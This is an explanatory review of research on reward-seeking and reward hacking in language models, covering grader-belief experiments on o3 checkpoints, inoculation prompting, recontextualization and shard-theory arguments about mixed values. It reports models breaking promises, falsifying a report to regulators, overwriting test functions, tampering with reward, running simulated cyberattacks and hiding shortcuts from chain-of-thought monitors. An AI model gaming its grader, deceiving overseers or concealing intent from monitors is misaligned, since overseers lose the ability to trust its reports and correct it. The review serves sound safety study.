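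Selection therefore leaves several candidates, and which one training produces also depends on what the network starts with and what it learns easily. There are many possible long-term goals, and nearly all of them would lead to scheming, so in one sense schemers far outnumber fitness-seekers. But a schemer has to work out repeatedly why reward serves its goal, and training may favour agents that skip that reasoning. A schemer that only seeks reward during training might even lose its original goal through disuse. Nobody knows how strong each of these arguments is.

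A mixture of narrow drives is closest to what shard theory would predict, but such a mixture does badly on new kinds of task. If the model also has some tendency to predict what the grader will reward, that tendency can succeed where no narrow drive applies, and each success strengthens it.

A fair test before release would expose a reward-seeker, but a competent schemer would try to pass it. If developers keep retraining a model until it passes, the model might end up with good motives, or with bad ones that tests can't detect.

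Mallen and Shlegeris say their model won't help much if what an agent learns early in training restricts everything it learns later. An agent that was penalised a few times for an obvious hack might never try a subtler version, even if the subtler one would earn more. Geodesic's toy models are similarly sensitive to where training begins. A reader added that Mallen and Shlegeris's model leaves out reflection, in which an agent thinks about its own goals and revises them. Their definition of a motive is also loose enough to describe any behaviour, so the model makes firm predictions only with added assumptions about which motives are initially likely.

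### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can tell whether an agent pursues reward or its developers' goals only if the agent believes that the grader's criteria differ from those goals.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to measure reward-seeking. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The model may want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. The grader may also be an evaluator or a monitor that has no role in training.

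When a capable model is told in its prompt what the grader likes, it often recognises this as a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, noticed the contrast between grader and user and wrote code in the user's preferred style. Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which changes what a model believes by training it on invented documents that treat the belief as true. They generated about 4,600 documents for each belief, including company style guides, training manuals and transcripts of staff meetings. The documents described what people and graders preferred but never how AI models behaved, so the model couldn't simply copy an example.

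Most of the beliefs concerned trivial matters of coding style. The three choices were whether to build a Python list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program stop. None of these choices has a right answer, so correctness would not hide the effect of a belief.

Changing one belief at a time didn't work. A model that learned its grader liked comprehensions might infer that users liked them too and write them to be helpful. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and complied.

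The team therefore gave each model two opposing beliefs, such as that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. They gave a second copy the reverse beliefs and compared the two. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measure is

gap = log-odds of R (grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − log-odds of R (grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions),

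where the log-odds of R is ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, where there is little room to move, so a rise from 90% to 99% counts as much as one from 50% to about 92%.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right target every time. On three other kinds of task, it also worked for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. The team thinks the training caused this, because the original model already favoured the grader and the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well. That is plausible, but it means the sign of the method's result isn't always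 reliable. Changes between versions of a model are safer evidence than a single reading.

### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then examined four checkpoints, versions of the model saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions of disagreement. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law.

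Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whichever authority the grader opposed. When the grader wasn't involved, the gaps changed comparatively little, so it's unlikely that later checkpoints had just become more responsive to any belief about authority. The team also found that the trend wasn't explained by later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, or by their reasoning for longer and so remembering the documents more often. But the increase was clear on only some tasks. It was smaller and less certain in a set of realistic programming exercises, for example.

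Because the choice of quotation marks is harmless, the team also used documents that set honesty against finishing the task. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing its assignment.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise: grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
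|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. In one run, the late checkpoint's reasoning mentioned that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure and called the planned action "explicit deception", but the model still went ahead. In a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report to regulators, the gap was again small early in training and large later.

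The late checkpoint changed its behaviour when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. When it believed the grader rewarded finishing, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. It may already have assumed that graders mostly reward finished work, which would be a sensible thing to learn from coding tasks. If so, telling such a model that honesty earns reward can make it look honest without making it value honesty.

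The early checkpoint's results are harder to interpret, because both sets of documents lowered its rate of promise-breaking well below the starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much text about honesty made the model more honest, whatever the grader preferred. Since both sets discussed honesty, comparing the two columns partly corrects for this effect, but the individual percentages still depend on the documents as well as the model.

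The team also tested models that others had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The average shift towards the grader's preference on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Nobody had trained these models to follow a grader's preferences about Python style, so the increases suggest that learning to cheat can encourage a more general tendency to pursue what graders want. The size of this effect seems to vary greatly between models.

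### How far the method can be trusted

These results apply to coding tasks and closely related dilemmas. A model might think about graders when it writes code but not when it discusses someone's divorce. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular set of tasks. They chose coding partly because they expected the effect to be strongest there.

The method also relies on the model recalling an implanted belief when it is relevant. In some environments it rarely did, which could make a reward-seeker look indifferent. The team matched the documents about each authority for length, tone and variety, but couldn't rule out that some other difference made the grader's preferences more persuasive. The checkpoints also weren't the o3 that OpenAI released, which went through safety training as well.

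Other evidence avoids the problem of invented documents because it comes from models whose beliefs nobody had altered. When Højmark and colleagues gave two of the o3 checkpoints tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the models reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy a grader in 39–42%. They also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which found internal activity that tracked how hackable an environment was. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which suggests that thoughts about the grader contributed to its success.

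An independent attempt to repeat the main result did not find the same effect. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This was a course project on one model, and Olmo's training may have done less to encourage reasoning about graders. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces the trend seen in o3.

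### Does more varied training favour reward-seeking?

The difference between models may come from the variety of tasks in their training. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical toy model to study when training should favour reasoning about reward over habits that earn reward without such reasoning. It supports the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) restates the framework, in which a model has several motives it might act on in each kind of task, and each leads to behaviour with some expected reward. A high reward improves the skill involved and strengthens the motive at the expense of the others. Both changes carry over to other tasks, especially similar ones.

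A rough calculation, much simpler than the toy model, shows why the variety of tasks could matter. Suppose a training run consists of 1,000 attempts, and the model initially reasons about reward in 1% of them, or about 10. In the others it relies on habits that each work for only one kind of task. With 10 kinds of task, each habit gets about 99 rounds of practice, compared with 10 for reward-seeking. With 500 kinds, each habit gets about 2, while reward-seeking still gets 10 because it is useful on every task. Reward-seeking gets more practice than each habit once there are more than about 100 kinds of task, or about 1,000 if the model initially reasons about reward in only 0.1% of attempts.

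In the toy model, too, enough variety can make up for a low starting probability of reward-seeking. The boundary beyond which reward-seeking wins is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor. If real training works this way, making reward-seeking rare at the start would delay the problem without removing it.

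This argument depends on reward-seeking carrying over between tasks better than other motives do. One commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well, though nobody would call it reward-seeking. Trying to do what the user asked carries over too, and with accurate graders, varied training should strengthen that motive as well, since it also succeeds on every task. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where graders reward something users don't want, or where the agent can guess what the grader will check more easily than what the user meant.

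In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research took up the wider question of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their paper, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures behind these changes. They checked it on several training pipelines and models, and hope that measurements will give people common ground for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Others could use the framework to check whether variety strengthens reward-seeking.

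The framework describes how widespread traits are, so anyone applying it to reward-seeking needs a way to recognise that trait. Recognising it is easy when a model writes about its grader, but a model can also respond to its grader without mentioning it.

The o3 results don't test the toy model's claim about variety, because Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later stages of one training run. A direct test would train copies of a model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, using the same total computing power for each copy, then measure how strongly each one sides with its grader. Including some runs with nearly perfect graders would show whether variety favours reward-seeking in particular or any motive that works on every kind of task.

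### Was Turner wrong?

Turner measures something different from what Højmark's team measures. For Turner, a reward optimiser gives up the task to get the reward, even if it has no concept of reward. For Højmark's team, a reward-seeker must represent its grader but needn't give up anything.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example that shows how much the definitions differ. A model identifies a way to hardcode the answers to some tests, infers that a grader would probably notice, and does the task properly. Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study, counts this as reward-seeking even though the model didn't cheat. Under Turner's definition, the example doesn't show whether the model was seeking reward, because it got both the reward and the finished task.

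The o3 experiments have the same limitation. Code works equally well with single or double quotation marks, so following the grader's preference didn't hurt the model's performance on the task. In the promise test, the model completed its assignment even when it broke its promise. It acted dishonestly and against what it believed its developers wanted, but it never had to choose between reward and task completion. A fairly weak interest in reward, which Turner expected agents to have, could determine a choice of style. The promise-breaking is harder to explain that way, because the late checkpoint's behaviour depended so heavily on the grader's preference.

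One of the team's examples comes close to the choice Turner describes. A user asked for an odd number, but information attached to the request showed that a grader would reward even ones, and a late o3 checkpoint gave an even number. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often models do this.

In his later essay, Turner said he would be proved wrong if a system trained by standard reinforcement learning chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied contexts and tried to influence the reward signal itself. Hacker-Opus tampered with its reward, which meets the last condition but doesn't establish the 70% figure. It is debatable whether training on 80 environments chosen for their flaws counts as standard. Turner also asked whether reinforcement learning could produce such a system in a model that had never read about AI, and experiments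 on ordinary language models can't answer that.

So his narrow prediction survives, though with less support than in 2022. His point that reward isn't an agent's goal by definition has held up better, since the same measurement found a strong effect in o3 and none in Olmo. But he also advised researchers at the time to treat reward-seeking as unlikely unless someone could explain how it would arise. A plausible explanation now exists. A model acquires knowledge of graders before reinforcement learning, which then strengthens its reasoning about them. The o3 checkpoints behaved as that explanation predicts.

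Whether a model wants reward for its own sake may not matter much to a developer, because a model that keeps promises only when it thinks its grader values them is unreliable either way. But the difference would matter if earning reward required failing the task. Researchers could test that case with Højmark's method, using invented documents to convince a model that its grader gives full marks to an empty file and none to a working program, then asking it for the program.

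## Does correct reward produce the intended values?

Flawed graders can teach models to cheat, but a grader that never rewards cheating doesn't always prevent it. In 2025, researchers working with Alex Turner trained a language model only on honest answers, and it cheated more often than before. Other groups have left a flawed reward in place and changed the accompanying instructions so that the flaw does less harm. Both kinds of experiment test an idea central to shard theory, that a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, including ones the developers didn't want.

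### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) describes experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on simple Python problems. Each problem came with several test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, one problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for 10, 20 and 0. Code could pass the wrong test only by treating it as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

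The team first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case the wrong ones, and added that it wouldn't be rewarded otherwise. With this instruction, 28% of its answers were hacks. The team then sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and used a language model to filter out any remaining hacks. Azarbal also checked answers by hand and removed two or three hacks that the filter had missed. That left 146 examples, each with written reasoning followed by honest code.

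The team finetuned GPT-4o-mini on two versions of these examples. The control version kept the instruction to pass the tests. The other omitted it, so the same answers appeared to follow an ordinary request. On new problems of the same kind, the control model hacked less than before training, but the model trained without the instruction hacked significantly more.

Finetuning on the examples the team kept is the same update as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for each, so it makes every word in them more likely, including the reasoning. The instruction had led the model to reason about the tests, and some of that reasoning remained in answers that ended honestly. In the smallest-number problem, the model's reasoning identified the wrong test and included the idea of adding a condition to work around it, but the final code was correct. Training on such an answer with the instruction deleted taught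 the model to reason about workarounds without being asked, which could lead to a hack on a new problem.

The write-up also reports that this training produced nearly as much hacking as training on only hacks with the instruction to hack left in. One commenter called that comparison misleading, because a model trained on hacks it was told to write may learn only to follow instructions. The objection is fair, and some developers now use that effect deliberately.

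### Was the reasoning to blame?

The team's explanation would be less interesting if nearly every example had contained a plan to cheat. When a reader asked to see random examples, Azarbal drew ten, of which two looked clearly suspicious, one was borderline and seven looked innocent. A language model then judged the reasoning in the honest answers and found that 50% mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one of the tests was wrong.

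The reader thought these proportions were quite high and suggested that the filtering might explain them. When a problem is hard to hack, the closest a model can come to hacking it is to talk about hacking and then answer honestly. A dataset of honest answers might contain many such cases. Azarbal replied that the team had sampled ten answers per problem, so they could often find an honest answer even to problems that the model usually hacked. Azarbal guessed that halving the mentions of tests would remove about 40% of the effect in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in other models.

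Those two guesses differ because a model can sometimes pass a trait to a copy of itself through text that seems unrelated to the trait. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and it works best when both models start from the same network. The team checked for it by training other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. GPT-4o hacked more after training without the instruction. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with, hacked less. But all of these models hacked more than their controls, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation. It may still be why the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini.

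The drop in the GPT-4.1 models also makes sense if training on the honest endings discourages hacking while training on the reasoning encourages it. A model that already thinks about hacking on most problems would learn little from the reasoning, so the endings would matter more.

Turner had suggested beforehand that perfect labels might still produce bad behaviour, and he regards the result as a success for his view of reward. In his words, the trained policy "also depends on which intermediate computations get rewarded". One commenter believed Turner's older claim about the computations inside the network, but thought the experiment showed only that training on a line of written reasoning makes the model reason that way more often. An update could make the same words more likely by strengthening a different computation from the one that first produced them.

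Several readers suggested finetuning on the code alone, without the reasoning. If the extra hacking disappeared, the written reasoning would be the likely cause. Azarbal agreed that this test would be valuable. The team had confirmed the effect only on these coding problems and a multiple-choice version of them, and thought it almost certainly did not explain why leading models cheat. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not involve deleting an instruction after the model writes an answer and before it trains on that answer.

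### Grading the reasoning too

If bad reasoning can spoil good answers, developers might try to grade the reasoning too. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) tested this on chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before it answers. GPT-4o could read a stronger model's reasoning and catch many of its exploits. When the researchers made GPT-4o's verdict part of the reward, a little training produced more capable and better-aligned agents. With too much training, the agents still cheated at a significant rate but stopped revealing their intentions in their reasoning.

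Google later found a similar effect in a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

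If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model left out of its reasoning rose from 11 to 46. A developer who read only the reasoning would have seen an improvement, because the number mentioned there fell from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention them less.

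These results are consistent with Azarbal's. The reasoning a model learns from seems to affect what it does later, but a model can avoid a penalty on its written reasoning by writing something else. Azarbal noticed this tension and was wary of training against a monitor that looks for suspicious intentions. Choosing the context in which a model reasons is less direct, but it doesn't reward the model for hiding anything from a monitor.

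### How cheating can spread

Developers want to limit what models learn from cheating because a model that learns to cheat can also learn to misbehave in much broader ways. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives a short history of it.

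In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking could have the same effect. They gave a model synthetic documents, then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments from the company's real training. Models that discovered how to hack the tasks then misbehaved in unrelated situations, as Golechha, Black and Bloom recount in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Ordinary safety training with human feedback removed the misbehavior on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

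Training a model to cheat when the harm is minor can also make it cheat more when the harm is serious. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 on invented tasks in which cheating did only minor harm. Its rate of successful cheating on tasks where cheating did serious harm rose from 28% before finetuning to 78% after. Finetuning on tasks without oversight also raised the rate at which it cheated by evading oversight, from 23% to 50%. The training and test tasks were similar in structure, so the model did not have to generalise as far as the difference in harm suggests.

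*Training a misaligned reward seeker* compares Anthropic's Hacker-Opus with the checkpoint it started from. Hacker-Opus carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in simulated tests and the checkpoint never did, so the training on hackable tasks is a plausible cause of the attacks.

But cheating doesn't always spread this way. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned to hack in certain contexts and sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar environments. Otherwise it changed very little, and it did not become broadly misaligned. It was trained only with reinforcement learning, whereas Betley's team used supervised examples and MacDiarmid's first trained on synthetic documents. These differences in training may help explain the different results, but the models and tasks also differed.

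MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the spread from cheating to other misconduct depends on what a model has learned from human text, where the two usually appear together. A model that cheats may therefore take on the other traits of someone who cheats. If this explanation is right, the same reward for the same cheat could have different effects depending on whether the model has been given reason to treat the cheat as wrong.

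### Giving permission in advance

Inoculation prompting uses this. During training, developers add an instruction that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, such as "reward hacking is fine on these tasks", and they remove it before deployment. The model may still learn to take the shortcut when it has permission, but the training should have less effect on how it behaves without permission.

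One reason this could work is that a prompt permitting a shortcut already makes the model likely to take it, so training changes the model less. Suppose a model can either solve a problem properly or take a shortcut, and it trains on an example of the shortcut. As in the doorway example, the update shifts both logits by 1 minus the probability of the chosen option. With an ordinary prompt, the model takes the shortcut 5% of the time, so each logit moves by 0.95. With a prompt that permits the shortcut, the model takes it 90% of the time, so each logit moves by only 0.1. If the whole change carried over to ordinary prompts, training with the ordinary prompt would raise the rate of shortcuts there from 5% to 26% after one update, and training with the permissive prompt would raise it to 6%.

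Wichers and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with harmless traits in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model with a grader that rewarded answers for being both playful and brief, although they wanted only the playfulness. When they asked for brief answers during training and dropped the request afterwards, the model kept almost all of the playfulness it would otherwise have gained and almost none of the brevity. When a prompt produced more of a trait than the grader rewarded, the trait was sometimes rarer after training than before. The calculation also predicts this, because training would then reduce the trait.

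It also predicts that a prompt the model ignores won't help. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts tend to protect better when they bring out the unwanted trait more strongly. Yet *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that inoculation prompts for harmful traits often failed to bring out those traits before finetuning, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. The most effective of ten rewordings of one prompt told the model to act as a "villainous and wicked advisor".

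The most important result comes from Anthropic, where MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced the misconduct that followed reward hacking by 75 to 90%. They said Anthropic had begun using it to train Claude. Inoculation left the reward as easy to hack as before, but it changed the meaning of the hack, or at least how surprising it was. The experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

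### Changing the prompt after the answer

In the perfect-labels experiment, Azarbal's team had the model write its answers under an instruction that encouraged hacking, then removed the instruction before training. The team then reversed this approach in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026). The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misconduct, and the grader scores them as usual. Before updating the model, the team replaces that prompt with one that permits misconduct.

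Suppose a model is told "be honest" when it answers, but the training step replaces that instruction with "lie to the user". If the answer is honest, the model learns to be honest even when told to lie. If the answer is a lie that fooled the grader, the model learns to lie when told to lie, but not when told to be honest.

One experiment used coding problems with three visible test cases, the first of which was always wrong. The reward was the number of tests passed, so it favoured hacks over correct code. Ordinary training raised the share of hacks to as much as 33%. Another method had the model write its answers under an instruction not to hack, then trained it on those answers under an instruction to pass the tests by any means. With this method, the share of hacks was about 11%, and more than 53% of the model's solutions were correct.

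In another test, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote emails, and a lie detector that caught 70% of lies helped to produce the reward. Undetected lies earned the most reward, followed by the truth, then detected lies. Ordinary training increased the rate of deception by up to 48.6 percentage points, while the best versions of recontextualization kept it near its starting level. Holding the model close to its starting point during training could also limit deception, but then the model improved less at the task.

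On a set of tasks with easily gamed scoring rules, Azarbal and colleagues found that cheating fell only when the training prompt was more permissive than the prompt used to generate the answers. Using the same prompt at both stages increased cheating, even if that prompt encouraged it. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's result, although MacDiarmid and colleagues also used one prompt for both stages. They measured how far misconduct spread beyond the hacked tasks, while Azarbal and colleagues measured the cheating itself, and a model could keep cheating on those tasks without misbehaving elsewhere.

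Developers don't have to foresee exactly how a model will cheat. A general instruction to overfit to the scoring rule worked better than one that described the trick for each task. This is useful because a developer who could describe every flaw in a grader would usually fix it. Some known flaws are hard to fix, such as people's tendency to prefer answers that flatter them. Recontextualization also reduced flattery, without making the answers worse.

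The method repeatedly trains the model on answers that ignore their instructions, and Azarbal and colleagues saw some decline in the model's general ability to follow instructions. They also warn that the protection may weaken in long training runs, which they have not tested. If the model eventually behaves the same way under every prompt, changing the prompt will have no effect.

### Misconduct behind a trigger

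A model taught that misconduct belongs in one context still misbehaves in that context. Tan and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well under its usual instructions, but the instruction "You are evil" easily brought the misconduct back. Telling the model that it writes insecure code, or even that it writes secure code, also brought the misconduct back to some degree.

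Dubiński and colleagues studied this problem, which they call conditional misalignment, in more detail and still found it after several common remedies. Besides inoculation, they tried mixing harmful examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and rewording requests for insecure code to give them an innocent purpose. They then asked the models general questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without a cue from the training data.

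| Training | Misaligned answers without the cue | Cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes (GPT-4o) | 0% | Being bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat (GPT-4o) | Under 0.4% | Answer formatted as Python code | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats (GPT-4o) | Near 0% | Answer formatted as Python code | 0.41% |
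| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Near 0% | Wording about preparing a class | 7.1% |

The third remedy worked far better than the others, although it still left some misconduct. The second is the most misleading. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data, GPT-4o passed the standard questions almost perfectly, but it gave misaligned answers a quarter of the time when the cue was present. Those answers showed as wide a range of misconduct as before, including harmful advice and extreme views on subjects unrelated to code.

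An inoculated model can still show the unwanted behavior when a prompt resembles its inoculation instruction. One dataset contained 90 innocuous facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. A model trained on it called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used a particular format. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers when the instruction was absent, but almost every time when it was present. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the persona in some of them, although it means the opposite. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only very similar wording brought the persona back, so the choice of prompt seems to matter a great deal.

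These experiments used small sets of supervised examples, often written by another model, whereas Anthropic's models wrote their own answers, with reasoning, during reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues tested some of these differences. When GPT-4.1 trained on false trivia answers that it had written itself, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when the inoculation prompt was repeated, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. With self-written training answers, harmless and opposite prompts no longer had any effect. Including reasoning in the training data also lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the inoculation prompt, from 18.4% to 3.1%. Most of that reduction remained when the team deleted the reasoning and left only the markers around it, so the content of the reasoning may account for just a small part.

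Dubiński and colleagues also suspect that inoculation works better for reward hacking than for insecure code or a Hitler persona, because hacking is less strongly associated with evil. They did not test reinforcement learning. Anthropic's figure of 75 to 90% may therefore hold up well, but the evaluations behind it did not include the inoculation prompt, and these experiments suggest that any remaining misalignment may appear when that prompt is present.

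### How much does an accurate reward still matter?

Azarbal and colleagues made the most direct comparison by replacing their weak lie detector with one that caught 95% of lies. Ordinary training then lowered the model's deception rate from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization, which changes the prompts, lowered it to 6.0%. Ordinary training also scored slightly higher on a measure that gave no credit for lies, 1.90 against 1.71. Recontextualization was therefore a small disadvantage with the better detector, although with the weak one it mostly prevented the lying that ordinary training taught.

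Improving the reward also worked better in *Steering RL Training*, which gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model programming problems that it could either solve or cheat on by overwriting the function that ran the tests. The paper compared penalising the hacks that a monitor caught with screening those attempts out of training. Penalties reduced hacking more at every level of monitor accuracy, though with inaccurate monitors they also reduced the model's coding ability more. Inoculation gave only modest protection, which varied a lot between runs. As is usual with penalties, the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor in some runs.

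An accurate reward is therefore still worth having, and where developers can get one, it usually helps more than clever prompting. In the perfect-labels experiment, the control model, which was trained on honest answers with an unaltered prompt, did improve. But the experiment also shows that correct labels are not enough by themselves, because a short instruction in the prompt made another model change in the opposite direction, even though it was trained on the same answers with the same scores.

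That supports Turner's view that a reward doesn't have to express the goal. In the email experiment, recontextualization produced fairly honest models from a reward that preferred successful lies. The results give less support to the hope that developers can predict what values a training schedule will produce. Telling a model never to adopt unexpected characters made it claim to be Hitler, which few people would have guessed. The experiments also don't show whether a well-behaved model values honesty or has only learned when dishonesty is expected of it. The opposing beliefs that OpenAI used to measure reward-seeking could help distinguish the two.

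*Training a misaligned reward seeker* warns that reward hacking is very hard to eliminate from large amounts of reinforcement learning, and will probably get harder to eliminate as models become more capable. It recommends attacking training environments to find loopholes, monitoring models' behavior in them, and using inoculation for the hacks that get through. Developers who follow this advice should also record the hacks they find and the prompts they use. Dubiński and colleagues could find their triggers because they knew what was in the training data, and they doubt that anyone without that knowledge would guess the right cues.

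## Is it enough if only some of an agent's values are right?

Training often leaves an agent with a mixture of intended and unintended motives. In *Shard Theory*, Udell argues that such a mixture could still be very valuable, because alignment success is "substantially continuous". In his view, if developers give an AI some human values alongside many alien ones, the human values will represent people in the bargaining among the agent's values as it becomes more capable. They might end up as only a small fraction of the agent's overall preferences, but Udell reasons that a small fraction of everything an advanced AI could ever reach is still an enormous amount.

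In Udell's view, each improvement in training gets people a little more of what they value. But if value is fragile, an objective that is 90% right may be worth almost nothing.

### Trading between values

Turner similarly thinks it should be much easier to align part of an agent's motivation perfectly than to align all of it. He also thinks that the more interests are represented in a bargain, the more likely it is that some of them are good for people.

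He explains how different values could coexist in a reply to *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022), a critique by Nate Soares of MIRI. An agent that wants both diamonds and staples has to divide its energy and materials between them, but wanting one doesn't mean opposing the other. It can specialise, for example by using one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples. Suppose the first comet could yield 10 tonnes of diamonds or 2 of staples, and the second could yield 2 tonnes of diamonds or 10 of staples. Splitting each comet equally gives 6 tonnes of each, while specialising gives 10 tonnes of each.

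Other values conflict directly. Someone who enjoys mocking a rival group and also wants to be kind to its members can't satisfy both desires by dividing resources. Turner expects that more powerful values may then eliminate weaker ones.

He also doubts that partial success scales smoothly down to very weak values. A very weak value might never form, might not connect to the agent's planning, or might be inactive when the agent thinks about itself. A value that training rewarded 1% of the time could therefore have no influence.

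### Why the shape of a value matters

A value might receive no resources even if it keeps its influence on the agent. For example, suppose an agent gives human welfare a weight of 0.1 and paperclips a weight of 0.9, and has 100 units of a resource to divide between them. If people get x units, paperclips get 100 − x.

If both utilities are linear, every unit counts as much as the last, and the agent maximises

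0.1x + 0.9(100 − x) = 90 − 0.8x.

Each unit given to people lowers the total by 0.8, so people get nothing. If both utilities are logarithmic, each extra unit matters less than the one before, and the agent maximises

0.1 ln x + 0.9 ln(100 − x).

The division is best when one more unit would add the same amount to the total on either side, so 0.1/x = 0.9/(100 − x) and x = 10. People get 10%, although the weights haven't changed.

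The two utilities can also have different shapes:

| Utility from human welfare | Utility from paperclips | Units for people | Units for paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 0 | 100 |
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 10 | 90 |
| Logarithmic | Linear | 0.11 | 99.89 |
| Linear | Logarithmic | 91 | 9 |

The exact numbers in the last two rows depend on the units, but whatever the units, the logarithmic value gets a fixed amount and the linear one gets the rest. With a million units to divide, people would still get 0.11 units in the third case, and all but 9 in the fourth. How much people get therefore depends heavily on whether the agent's other values are easy to satisfy.

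Udell infers that values making up a small fraction of the agent's utility function will get a small fraction of the future. This inference holds in the second row of the table but fails in the first. Trade helps a little, since even the linear agent would give people any resource more than nine times as useful for welfare as for paperclips.

Genuine bargaining would help more. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard model, assumes that either side can refuse a deal. It raises each side's gain to the power of that side's bargaining strength, multiplies the two results, and picks the deal with the highest product. If utilities are linear and both sides get nothing when talks fail, the chosen deal maximises x^0.1 × (100 − x)^0.9, which again gives x = 10.

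But it isn't clear that a shard can veto anything. Wentworth granted that a well-aligned shard would have to gain something if every shard had a veto and was intelligent enough to use it, but he called this a very specific story with a lot of assumptions. If the shards' influences simply add up, a group with similar goals and most of the total influence can control everything the agent does. Another commenter complained that shard theory doesn't explain how simple reflexes develop into negotiating parties, and Turner agreed that the gap was substantial.

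### Would a weak value survive reflection?

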